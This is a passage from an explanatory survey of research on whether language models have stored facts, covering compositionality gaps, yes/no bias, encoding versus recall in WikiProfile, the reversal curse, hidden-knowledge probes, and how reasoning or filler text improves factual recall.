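Even for birthdays, the argument has two qualifications. First, the weights may contain part of the information. A model that has learned only that someone was born in June has a 1 in 30 chance of naming the day. Second, the argument applies only to a procedure that settles on one answer. With pass@k, the evaluator uses the reference answer to find a correct one among k tries, which adds information from outside the model, so the limit does not apply. A model that picked dates at random would get a birthday right at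 least once in 100 tries about 24% of the time.

Most questions also have less arbitrary answers than a birthday. Even a birth year is easier to guess, because a person's career narrows it to a few decades. Zhao and colleagues discuss two ways a question can depart from their definition.

One is that some answers may be more likely than others. The limit then becomes

Pr[Ŷ ≠ Y | c] ≥ (H(Y | c) − I(Y; M | c) − log 2) / log m,

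where H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer before anyone consults the model. Suppose a set of questions about native languages has 20 possible answers, French is correct for 60% of the people, and the other 19 languages are equally likely. A model with no information about the individuals must be wrong at least 39% of the time, compared with 77% if all the languages were equally likely. By always saying "French" it would be wrong 40% of the time, so it could come very close to the limit without having stored anyone's native language.

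The answer may also follow from other facts. Zhao and colleagues write such an answer as f(c, K), where K is background knowledge and f is the reasoning that connects it to the question. For the question about Princess Diana, K is her birthday and the dates of the prime ministers. The inequalities still hold, but they no longer support the proxy, because the weights can contain all the information needed for the answer without storing the answer itself. A correct reply is then evidence that the model has K, or at least enough of it.

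### When the parts are stored but the answer isn't

Many benchmarks consist of multi-hop questions, such as "In what year was the singer of 'Heartbreak Hotel' born?" A model can answer by recalling that Elvis Presley sang it and that he was born in 1935. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often failed on questions like this even when they answered both parts correctly. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it gets every part right.

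In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found the same gap in newer models. They tested models on four tasks, two about facts and the others about translation and arithmetic. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it did not shrink between the models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Models that reason before answering had smaller gaps than comparable models that don't. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 31%, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and o4-mini's was 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o.

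More recent models have almost closed the gap when they can write out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that combine facts in ways that are unlikely to appear in training text, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual facts right, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason.

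Models did much worse when they had to answer immediately. On two-step questions, GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Greenblatt designed the questions so that guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, so the newer models were clearly combining facts without writing anything down. For Opus 4 and Gemini, the prompts added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the models more computation but no information. Without the numbers, they scored 17% and 46%. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning and Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

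Experiments with controlled training data make it unlikely that models generally fail combined questions because they haven't properly stored the parts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about people and their friends. Even when the models answered individual questions with 97% accuracy, they failed to combine the facts. Training on examples that combined facts about some people helped with new questions about those people, but not with questions about anyone else. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models without a chain of thought couldn't combine two invented facts they had learned, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

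Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause in a small model trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model learned every individual fact but failed whenever the second step needed a fact it had seen only on its own in training. The lower layers correctly identified the intermediate item (Elvis Presley, in the earlier example), but the upper layers hadn't learned to look up a further fact about it. The researchers then trained the upper layers further on individual facts, presented in the form in which the lower layers pass them on. The model improved substantially on the combined questions, although this training included no combined examples.

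This makes it hard to label questions "known" or "unknown". For example, a model might have stored that rubidium's atomic number is 37 and that Roger Martin du Gard won the 1937 Nobel Prize in Literature.

| Question | Label from a direct answer | Label after a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| What is the atomic number of rubidium? | Known | Known |
| Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1937? | Known | Known |
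| Who won it in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium? | Often unknown | Usually known |

For a search agent, "known" is the right label for the last question, because the model can answer it without searching. Lin and colleagues' phrase for such questions, "solvable with parametric knowledge", is accurate. For a count of stored facts, both "known" and "unknown" are misleading. The model has two facts, which are all it needs to answer the question, but labeling the question "known" would count three, and labeling it "unknown" would imply that a necessary fact is missing.

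A correct answer to a multi-hop question doesn't show that the model used every fact the question depends on. When Llama 3 3B correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, Khandelwal and Pavlick usually found no trace of the director's name in its internal activations. They included only cases where the model could also answer both parts of the question separately, so it knew who the director was. But if a model can go straight from a film to a year, it might also do so for a film whose director it doesn't know, perhaps by guessing from the film's age.

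### Leaning towards "no"

Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to get right without knowing anything. A model that had stored 4% of the facts, recalled all of them and guessed at random on the rest would score 52%, the same as the two models in the earlier table. Models also don't always guess yes and no equally often.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 on seven datasets. They first sorted each model's questions by whether it knew the answer, had a wrong answer, or didn't know, using a version of the proxy that let the model decline to answer. They then turned the questions into two formats. In one, the model had to say yes or no. In the other, it chose between two options that meant the same as "yes" and "no", such as a statement and its negation, so it didn't have to produce the word "no".

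For each format, they measured the model's lean towards "no", which is its accuracy on questions whose answer is no minus its accuracy on questions whose answer is yes. A model that always says "no" has a lean of 1. Their negative bias score is half the difference between the lean in the yes-or-no format and that in the two-option format, so it measures a preference for the word "no" rather than for negative claims in general.

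The bias was strongest on questions the model had declined to answer. The score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Song and colleagues conclude that models use "no" as a shortcut when they lack the relevant knowledge. They also conclude that chain of thought tends to make the bias worse, since the score rose in most cases when the models reasoned. The table below gives their averages for the declined questions, with the last column calculated from the others.

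| Model | Lean, yes-or-no format: direct → chain of thought | Lean, two-option format: direct → chain of thought | Negative bias score: direct → chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 → 0.54 | −0.15 → −0.22 | 0.40 → 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.26 → −0.03 | 0.28 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 → 0.33 | 0.13 → 0.17 | −0.04 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 → 0.42 | −0.16 → −0.05 | 0.21 → 0.24 |

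On these questions, chain of thought raised the score for three of the four models, but it increased the lean in the yes-or-no format only for Mistral and GPT-4o and reduced it for the other two. The reduction was slight for Qwen, whose score rose because reasoning removed its lean in the other format. An evaluator who uses yes-or-no questions should care mainly about the lean in that format.

The size of the lean matters more for the proxy than the effect of reasoning. Qwen's lean with direct answers was 0.83. Since its accuracy on the "yes" questions can't be below zero, it must have answered at least 83% of the "no" questions correctly, even though it had declined to answer them when allowed to. In the formula, g for those questions is therefore at least 0.83, and a correct "no" is almost no evidence of a stored fact. A correct "yes" is much better evidence, because Qwen got at most 17%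 of the "yes" questions right. Some of these answers may still reflect knowledge, since a model can decline to answer a question even when it has stored the fact.

GPT-4o's answer about *Elizabeth and After* suggests how reasoning can lead to a false "no". Without a chain of thought, the model correctly answered that the book's author had attended the University of Toronto. With one, it correctly identified him as Matt Cohen, but wrote that there was no widely available information that he had attended the university, and answered no. It apparently treated a lack of evidence as evidence that the claim was false. Song and colleagues report that the model had answered correctly when they asked an open question in the sorting stage.

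Letting models reply "Unanswerable" almost removed the lean in three of the four models. With direct answers, it fell to 0.05 for Llama, −0.03 for Qwen and 0.00 for GPT-4o. But the option also led to fewer correct answers. Among the questions that Qwen had shown it knew, it switched to "Unanswerable" on 60% of those it had previously got right by answering "no". Asking which university the author attended is safer, because "no" can't be a correct answer.

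## Does a wrong answer show that the fact is missing?

A wrong answer from a strong language model is poor evidence that the fact is missing from its weights. Calderon and colleagues tested models on the same facts by asking them questions and by having them continue the Wikipedia passages that state those facts. The strongest models continued nearly all the passages correctly, including many whose facts they couldn't produce when asked. The smallest models usually failed both tests.

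### Ten questions about each fact

The test set, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Calderon and colleagues took the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts that would be hard to guess, write the questions, and use Google Search to discard any with more than one answer. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. It has these ten questions:

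| Number | What the model gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The passage about the band, cut off just before Paterson's name | Continue the sentence |
| 1 | The same passage, ending in a question | Name the bassist |
| 2 | A direct question in two phrasings, without the passage | Name the bassist |
| 2 | A reverse question in two phrasings, without the passage | Name the band |
| 4 | The direct and reverse questions, with four options each | Choose the answer |

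A direct question asks for what comes later in a Wikipedia passage, and a reverse question asks for what comes first. The passages are typically about 100 words long.

The researchers gave all ten questions to 13 models, with and without thinking. "Thinking" means the model's built-in reasoning mode, or a chain-of-thought prompt if it has none. They collected eight answers each time, about 4.5 million in total. A model passes a question if it gives more correct answers than incorrect.

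By the paper's definitions, a model encodes a fact if it passes either of the two passage tasks without thinking, and knows the fact if it passes all four questions that come without a passage or options. Together, the definitions give five profiles, shown here for the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk.

| Profile | Completes the passage about the gig | Passes all four questions without thinking | Passes all four with thinking |
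|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

In the fourth row, the model may have worked the answer out from other facts, or it may have stored the fact even though neither passage elicited it. Calderon and colleagues have no profile for a model that fails the passage tasks but passes all four questions without thinking, because this happened with fewer than 0.5% of facts.

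### How often the fact was there after all

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%. With thinking, these figures fell to 12% and 11%. (The paper's introduction gives the range without thinking as 25–33%, but its per-model results support 26–34%.)

Thinking helped much more with facts that the models had encoded than with facts they hadn't. Models with a built-in reasoning mode recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they hadn't recalled directly. For facts they hadn't encoded, the paper reports 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another, while the range calculated from the per-model results is 4–19%. Some of these percentages are based on very few facts. For example, there were only about 40 facts that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't encoded, and thinking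 recovered about six of them.

The same results show how often a failure means that the fact is missing, if the passage tasks are a good test of storage.

| Model | Facts encoded | Facts not known without thinking | Share of those not encoded | Facts not known even with thinking | Share of those not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 39% | 12% | 16% | 25% |
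| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 34% | 13% | 24% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 64% | 37% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 99% | 86% | 98% | 87% |

When GPT-5 failed without thinking, the fact was missing about one time in eight, compared with about one time in four when it failed even with thinking. A failure with thinking is therefore better evidence that the fact is missing, but even then GPT-5 had usually encoded it. Nearly all of the smallest Gemma model's failures were on facts it hadn't encoded.

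In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the one with 27 billion recalled 47%. These figures don't support their conclusion from the Gemma models that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve its recall. Recall failures became more common as a share of all facts only because the larger model had encoded five times as many. A comparison between two OpenAI models supports their view of recall better. Without thinking, GPT-4.1 recalled 69% of the facts it had encoded, while the newer GPT-5 recalled 65%.

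Whether a fact is missing or just not recalled matters to developers because the remedies differ. More training text or a larger model can supply missing facts, while a model that can't recall a stored fact may need different post-training or more time to think. A search agent can ignore the distinction when it answers, because it should search whenever it can't produce the fact.

### Rare facts

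Earlier researchers usually took failures on obscure facts as a sign that models hadn't stored them. To test this, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

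Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones, counting those it hadn't encoded. Most of that 24-point difference, about 19 points, came from facts it had encoded but didn't recall. The other 5 or so came from facts it hadn't encoded. Still, the share of facts it hadn't encoded was eleven times as high among the rare ones (5.5% against 0.5%).

Thinking raised recall by 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones, narrowing the recall gap between them from 21 points to 12.5. The recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap in all 13 models except the three smaller Gemma models, which often hadn't encoded the rare facts. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text, so the true effect of rarity may be larger.

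### Questions asked backwards

When a model fails a question that reverses the order in which it learned a fact, the failure can look like strong evidence that it has stored nothing it could use. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When they trained it on sentences with the name first, it got 50.0% right in the same direction and none in reverse. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

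A similar pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the famous child when given the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as success. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

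Multiple-choice questions give different results from open questions. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six models on the same kind of invented facts and tested them with both open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The results for Llama 3 8B were typical. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
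|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Name | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

In the second row, the model usually recognised a name it could hardly ever produce. In the last row, it could produce the name but barely beat chance when picking it from a list. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a stored fact as badly as an open question can.

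Lin, Fu and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts. When they told four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, most of the facts began with a name from the question or the options. A model that had learned facts with the name first could recall the description for each name among the options and see which matched, but a model that had learned them with the description first couldn't. One such model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, had composed it, and chose him.

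Calderon and colleagues found the same difference between producing and recognising answers for facts that models had learned in ordinary training. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions when the questions were open. When the models chose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse open questions from 9 points to 2.

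They conclude that models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. The multiple-choice results support only part of this. They show that a model which fails a reverse question has often stored enough to recognise the answer, but Lin, Fu and colleagues' experiment suggests that it may need the association in only one direction to do so. For the question about Bobby Paterson's band, the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that can go from a band to its bassist can check each option without any stored link from Paterson to the band. It can also rule out Friends Again, because former members of that group were among the band's founders, according to the question.

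Some direct evidence suggests that models store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse by hiding parts of a sentence and having the model fill them in. On invented celebrity facts, one method achieved 86.4% accuracy on reversed questions and another 45.0%. Both fell to 0% when the model never had to fill in the first item of the sentence during training. Even in the successful models, the internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably tell such a pair from certain pairs of different facts. These models seem to have learned a second entry for the reverse direction rather than a single fact they could use both ways, though they were small and the classifier could have missed a more complicated link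 between the two directions.

If so, a wrong reverse answer may mean that the reverse entry is missing while the direct one is present. WikiProfile would label this a recall failure, because both passage tasks ask for the direct answer. The effect on its results could be large. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it passed all four questions for 65% and the two direct questions for 82.9%. If knowing a fact required passing only the direct questions, the share of encoded facts that it failed to recall would drop from 35% to 17%.

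The reversal problem is worse for rare facts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, which says that a few words make up much of any text and most words are rare. A fact that appears only a few times may never appear in the reverse order.

### Answers that a model never gives

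A passage can elicit a fact only if the model can still state it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for facts that models had stored but might never produce. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and musicians' record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it, and had another model mark each answer as correct or incorrect. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. One score came from a classifier that judges answers from the model's internal activations.

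They calculated K again with three scores that rely only on the model's output probabilities: its probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and its probability of replying that the answer was correct when asked to check it. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the classifier's K is higher than the K from each of these scores.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Its candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

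| Score | Pairs in the right order | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of calling the answer correct | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Classifier on internal activations | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The classifier had the highest average K for every model and question type. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). These percentages are relative differences in how well the scores rank answers, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as 40%. They don't mean that a model has stored 40% more facts than it can express.

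For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about a sixth of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the classifier still ranked the reference answer first. The 9% falls to 7.2% if the model's own probability for the reference answer must also be below 1%. Sampling more answers would hardly help with facts like these.

Luck explains some of these cases but probably not most of them. With only four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random scorer would rank a single correct answer first 20% of the time. But the figures for the spouse questions imply an average of over 200 distinct candidates per question, and a random scorer would almost never rank a correct answer first among that many.

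A more serious concern is that some of the classifier's success may come from its own training. It was trained on 2,000 questions of the same four types, while the output-based scores had no such training. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a classifier of this kind can learn the task instead of revealing what the model encodes. It may also have learned to favour well-formed names, because all the correct answers in its training data matched a database entry exactly, while the wrong ones came from deliberately erratic sampling.

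Gekhman and colleagues took precautions against the obvious versions of this problem. They removed overlapping facts from the training and test questions. They trained the classifier only on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing the right answer with a wrong one, so that the classifier would learn to tell answers apart and not just detect the model's confidence. They also used wrong answers that the model itself had generated. This partly addresses a criticism made by Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, that earlier work relies on artificial statements unlike the text that models produce.

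Other researchers doubt that such classifiers detect anything as general as truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests them on statements increasingly unlike training text, and concludes that the signals they pick up depend on superficial resemblance to that text. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), subtitled "Mostly Not", cites evidence that classifiers trained on one kind of task fail on very different ones. *Inside-Out* doesn't need a classifier that generalizes so widely, because it trains and tests on the same types of question.

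### Could the passage give the answer away?

WikiProfile's main weakness is that a model might guess the missing words from the passage. Thinking is off and the answer doesn't appear in the passage, but 100 words can contain many clues. In their instructions for selecting facts, Calderon and colleagues use a sentence that calls Liam Broady a "British professional" and leaves the model to supply "tennis player", which they rate as an excellent choice. A model that had never encountered Broady could get this right by choosing among a few popular sports, though Paterson's name would be much harder to guess.

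Guessing would have to be very common to overturn the main result. Suppose GPT-5 completed every passage whose fact it had stored and correctly guessed half of the rest. Since it completed the passages for 95.3% of the facts, it would have stored 90.6% of them, and the facts it had stored but didn't directly recall would fall from 34% of the total to 29%. The smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the passages, so a weak model can't guess most of the answers from the passage alone. A stronger model will guess better. Testing it on passages about events after its training data ends would measure how much better, because it couldn't have stored those facts.

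The definitions also create part of the gap between encoding and knowing. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to encode a fact, but all four questions to know it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six independently. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%, so about a third of the facts would count as encoded but not recalled, even though the passage didn't help. Real results on the same fact aren't independent, which makes this effect smaller. The researchers chose the asymmetry deliberately, because one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, while reliable knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks. In their results, "fails to recall" means failing at least one of the four questions, and often the model could answer the others.

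*Inside-Out* defines a stored fact differently from WikiProfile, so its figures can't confirm WikiProfile's. WikiProfile counts a fact as stored if the model produces the answer when it sees the surrounding text. *Inside-Out* requires only that a classifier can use the model's activations to pick out the answer, even if someone else supplied that answer. A model could pass either test and fail the other. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of facts that the right context would bring out. One could check this by testing whether a Wikipedia passage elicits the answers that *Inside-Out*'s models never gave in 1,000 samples.

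Models are also most likely to have stored facts that appear in Wikipedia. Developers tend to give it priority in training data, and Calderon and colleagues chose it partly so that even small models would have encoded some of the facts. They acknowledge that their findings may not extend to other sources. GPT-5 has probably stored a much smaller share of the facts in local newspapers or equipment manuals than the 95% it encoded here, so a larger share of its wrong answers about them will be due to missing facts. *Inside-Out* gives an example with smaller models and harder questions. Its three models got only 21% right when they gave their most probable answer, and for about five in six of the questions they never got right, the classifier didn't rank the correct answer first either.

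## Why can reasoning recover facts that a direct answer misses?

A question like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" has nothing to work out, so it is surprising that reasoning helps a model answer it. Until recently, most evidence suggested that it wouldn't. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers at three conferences in 2024. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without.

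Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave the same result. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. They concluded that chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out steps and keep track of the results. Recalling where a band first played doesn't involve such steps.

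But few of these comparisons tested whether a model could produce a fact from memory. Sprague and colleagues' category for encyclopedic knowledge consisted mostly of open-book tasks, where the prompt supplies the relevant text. Many of the datasets in their own tests were multiple-choice, so the model only had to recognise the answer. They also studied models prompted to use chain of thought, rather than models trained to reason.

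On multiple-choice questions, chain of thought still helps more with reasoning than with knowledge, at least for an older model. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, divided MMLU's subjects into those that need symbolic reasoning and those that mostly need knowledge. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.4% on the first group, but only from 85.6% to 87.1% on the second.

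The result is different for open questions. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt) compares reasoning models' usual answers with the answers they give when forced to leave their reasoning empty. On TriviaQA, reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 45.2% to 60.1% and that of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 41.4% to 55.1%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained only 0.9 points.

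Some of this difference may come from how the models were trained rather than from reasoning itself. Developers train such models to reason before they answer, so a model may do badly with an empty reasoning section because it rarely saw one in training. A fairer comparison would use models trained to answer both with and without reasoning.

### The same weights in two modes

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested three such models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B) on the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions are built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They sampled 100 answers per question with reasoning on and 100 with it off, and calculated pass@k for every k up to 100.

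They chose pass@k to distinguish two ways reasoning could raise accuracy. Reasoning might make a model more likely to give a correct answer that it already gives occasionally. The advantage should then shrink as k grows, because direct answers would include the correct one after enough tries. Studies of mathematics and code have usually found this pattern when comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. Alternatively, reasoning might bring out correct answers that the model would hardly ever give directly, in which case the advantage should persist. On factual questions, the advantage persisted and often widened.

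To summarize each pair of curves in one number, they defined a measure of reasoning effectiveness, Ω:

Ω(N) = Σ k · [(pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without] / Σ k,

where both sums run from k = 1 to N, and N is 100. It is an average of the relative improvements in pass@k, with more weight on larger k. Suppose N were 3, and pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 were 0.20, 0.25 and 0.28 without reasoning and 0.26, 0.35 and 0.42 with it. The relative improvements would be 30%, 40% and 50%, and Ω would be (1 × 30 + 2 × 40 + 3 × 50)/6, or about 43%.

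Ω measures what reasoning makes possible over many tries, and gains on a single answer barely affect it. With N at 100, just over half the weight falls on values of k above 70, while pass@1 gets 1/5,050. Ω also uses relative improvements, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as 100%, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%. Gekhman and colleagues found that Ω was higher for less capable models, and suggested that these models have more knowledge that they can't express directly. That may be true, but weaker models also start from lower scores, so the same percentage-point gain counts for more.

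Reasoning didn't clearly help more on complex questions than on simple ones, which suggests that it doesn't help mainly by breaking questions into parts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the confidence interval of Ω for questions labelled "multi-step" or "requires reasoning" included zero, but there were so few of these questions that the test could easily have missed a real difference. The large gains on EntityQuestions, whose templates each ask for a single fact, are stronger evidence that reasoning does something besides splitting up questions.

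Reasoning could also raise pass@k by making a model's answers more varied, even if its recall were no better. Calderon and colleagues looked for this in WikiProfile and found that, with thinking on, models trained to reason gave a larger share of correct answers to the same question. If thinking only added variety, their answers should have become less consistent. The questions differed from Gekhman and colleagues', but both studies included Gemini 2.5 models.

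### Text that means nothing

Gekhman and colleagues then looked for the cause, using only Gemini 2.5 Flash because the experiments were expensive. One hypothesis was that reasoning helps by giving the model more computation, whatever the text says. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes, so text before the answer adds computation whose results the model can use when it answers.

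To test whether extra text helps even when it contains no useful content, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single answer was 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%.

The model might have been better at answering in its reasoning mode, perhaps because it saw more examples of that mode in training. To test this, the researchers also tried the sentence just once, which kept the model in reasoning mode with nothing useful to read but gave it much less text. It did consistently worse than with the long version, so the length of the text mattered in itself.

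One of the questions was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it restated the question, planned a web search that it couldn't carry out, and correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but got the year wrong after a single "Let me think." The model could have got this question right by luck, since its wrong answer was only a year off, so the evidence for the effect is the average over 1,000 questions.

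On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler text grew until the text reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined. No length of filler matched real reasoning over the whole range of k, so the researchers concluded that the content of the reasoning also matters.

For single answers, though, filler may account for most of the gain. In a later analysis, Gekhman and colleagues report that ordinary reasoning gave the model an accuracy of 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. That analysis left out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second, so the figures aren't exactly comparable with those above. If we take them at face value, filler would account for about three-quarters of the gain on the first set and almost nine-tenths on the second. If so, the content of the reasoning would matter mainly for answers that the model gives only rarely.

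*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) also provides some evidence of what happens inside a model while it reads filler. The researchers gave models arithmetic questions about facts, followed by rows of dots, and could read the relevant facts from the models' internal activations at the dots.

The filler result is useful for judging the proxy because "Let me think." contains no hints. If a model answers correctly after that sentence is repeated a hundred times, the information must have come from the weights or the question. The model might still have derived the answer silently, as newer models did when Greenblatt had them answer two-step questions immediately, but there is usually nothing to derive a book's author from.

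### Facts that lead to other facts

Gekhman and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it listed candidate answers, recalled related facts or described how it would search for the answer. It rarely derived the answer logically. The researchers suspected that recalling one fact makes related facts easier to recall, as psychologists have proposed for human memory, and called this factual priming.

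They tested the idea in four steps:

1. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the factual statements from each piece of reasoning.
2. They removed statements that only repeated the question.
3. They removed statements that gave away the answer. They did this both for the correct answer and for the one the model had chosen, in case it was wrong.
4. They gave the remaining facts back to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had it answer again, either with the facts in place of its reasoning or with reasoning off and the facts in the prompt.

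A list of facts also gives the model more text to read, so the researchers compared each version with filler of the same length. The facts worked considerably better than the filler in both cases. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full reasoning with the much shorter list of facts worked just as well.

The third step removed only statements that gave away the answer by linking it to the question. For the question about the Boardwalk, it would remove "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" but keep "Oasis were a Manchester band". A model could then do well by choosing among the names on the list. The researchers therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every statement mentioning the correct answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still clearly more than the filler.

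*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) describes a related test in which researchers removed every sentence that stated the answer from a written rationale before giving it to a model. The rationale helped almost as much without those sentences, so the useful information must have been spread through the text.

Even the strict filter can't fully separate priming from educated guessing, because related facts can also help a model that never learned the answer narrow down the candidates. Guessing is harder on EntityQuestions, where each question has many possible answers. Calderon and colleagues' results also support recall, because thinking far more often recovered facts that a model had encoded than facts it hadn't. When the related facts a model recalls are false, it is less likely to reach the right answer.

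### The tenth king of Nepal

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate priming with the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?"

| What the model was given | Its answer |
|---|---|
| The question, with reasoning off | Jitari Malla |
| The question, with reasoning on | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (correct) |
| The question and the recalled facts, with reasoning off | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev |
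| The question and filler of the same length, with reasoning off | Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king |

With reasoning on, the model listed all ten kings. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth and kept the statements about the first nine. Given this shortened list, the model answered correctly without reasoning, but it did not when given filler instead. In an article for Google Research, Gekhman and colleagues describe the first nine kings as a "semantic warm-up" for the tenth.

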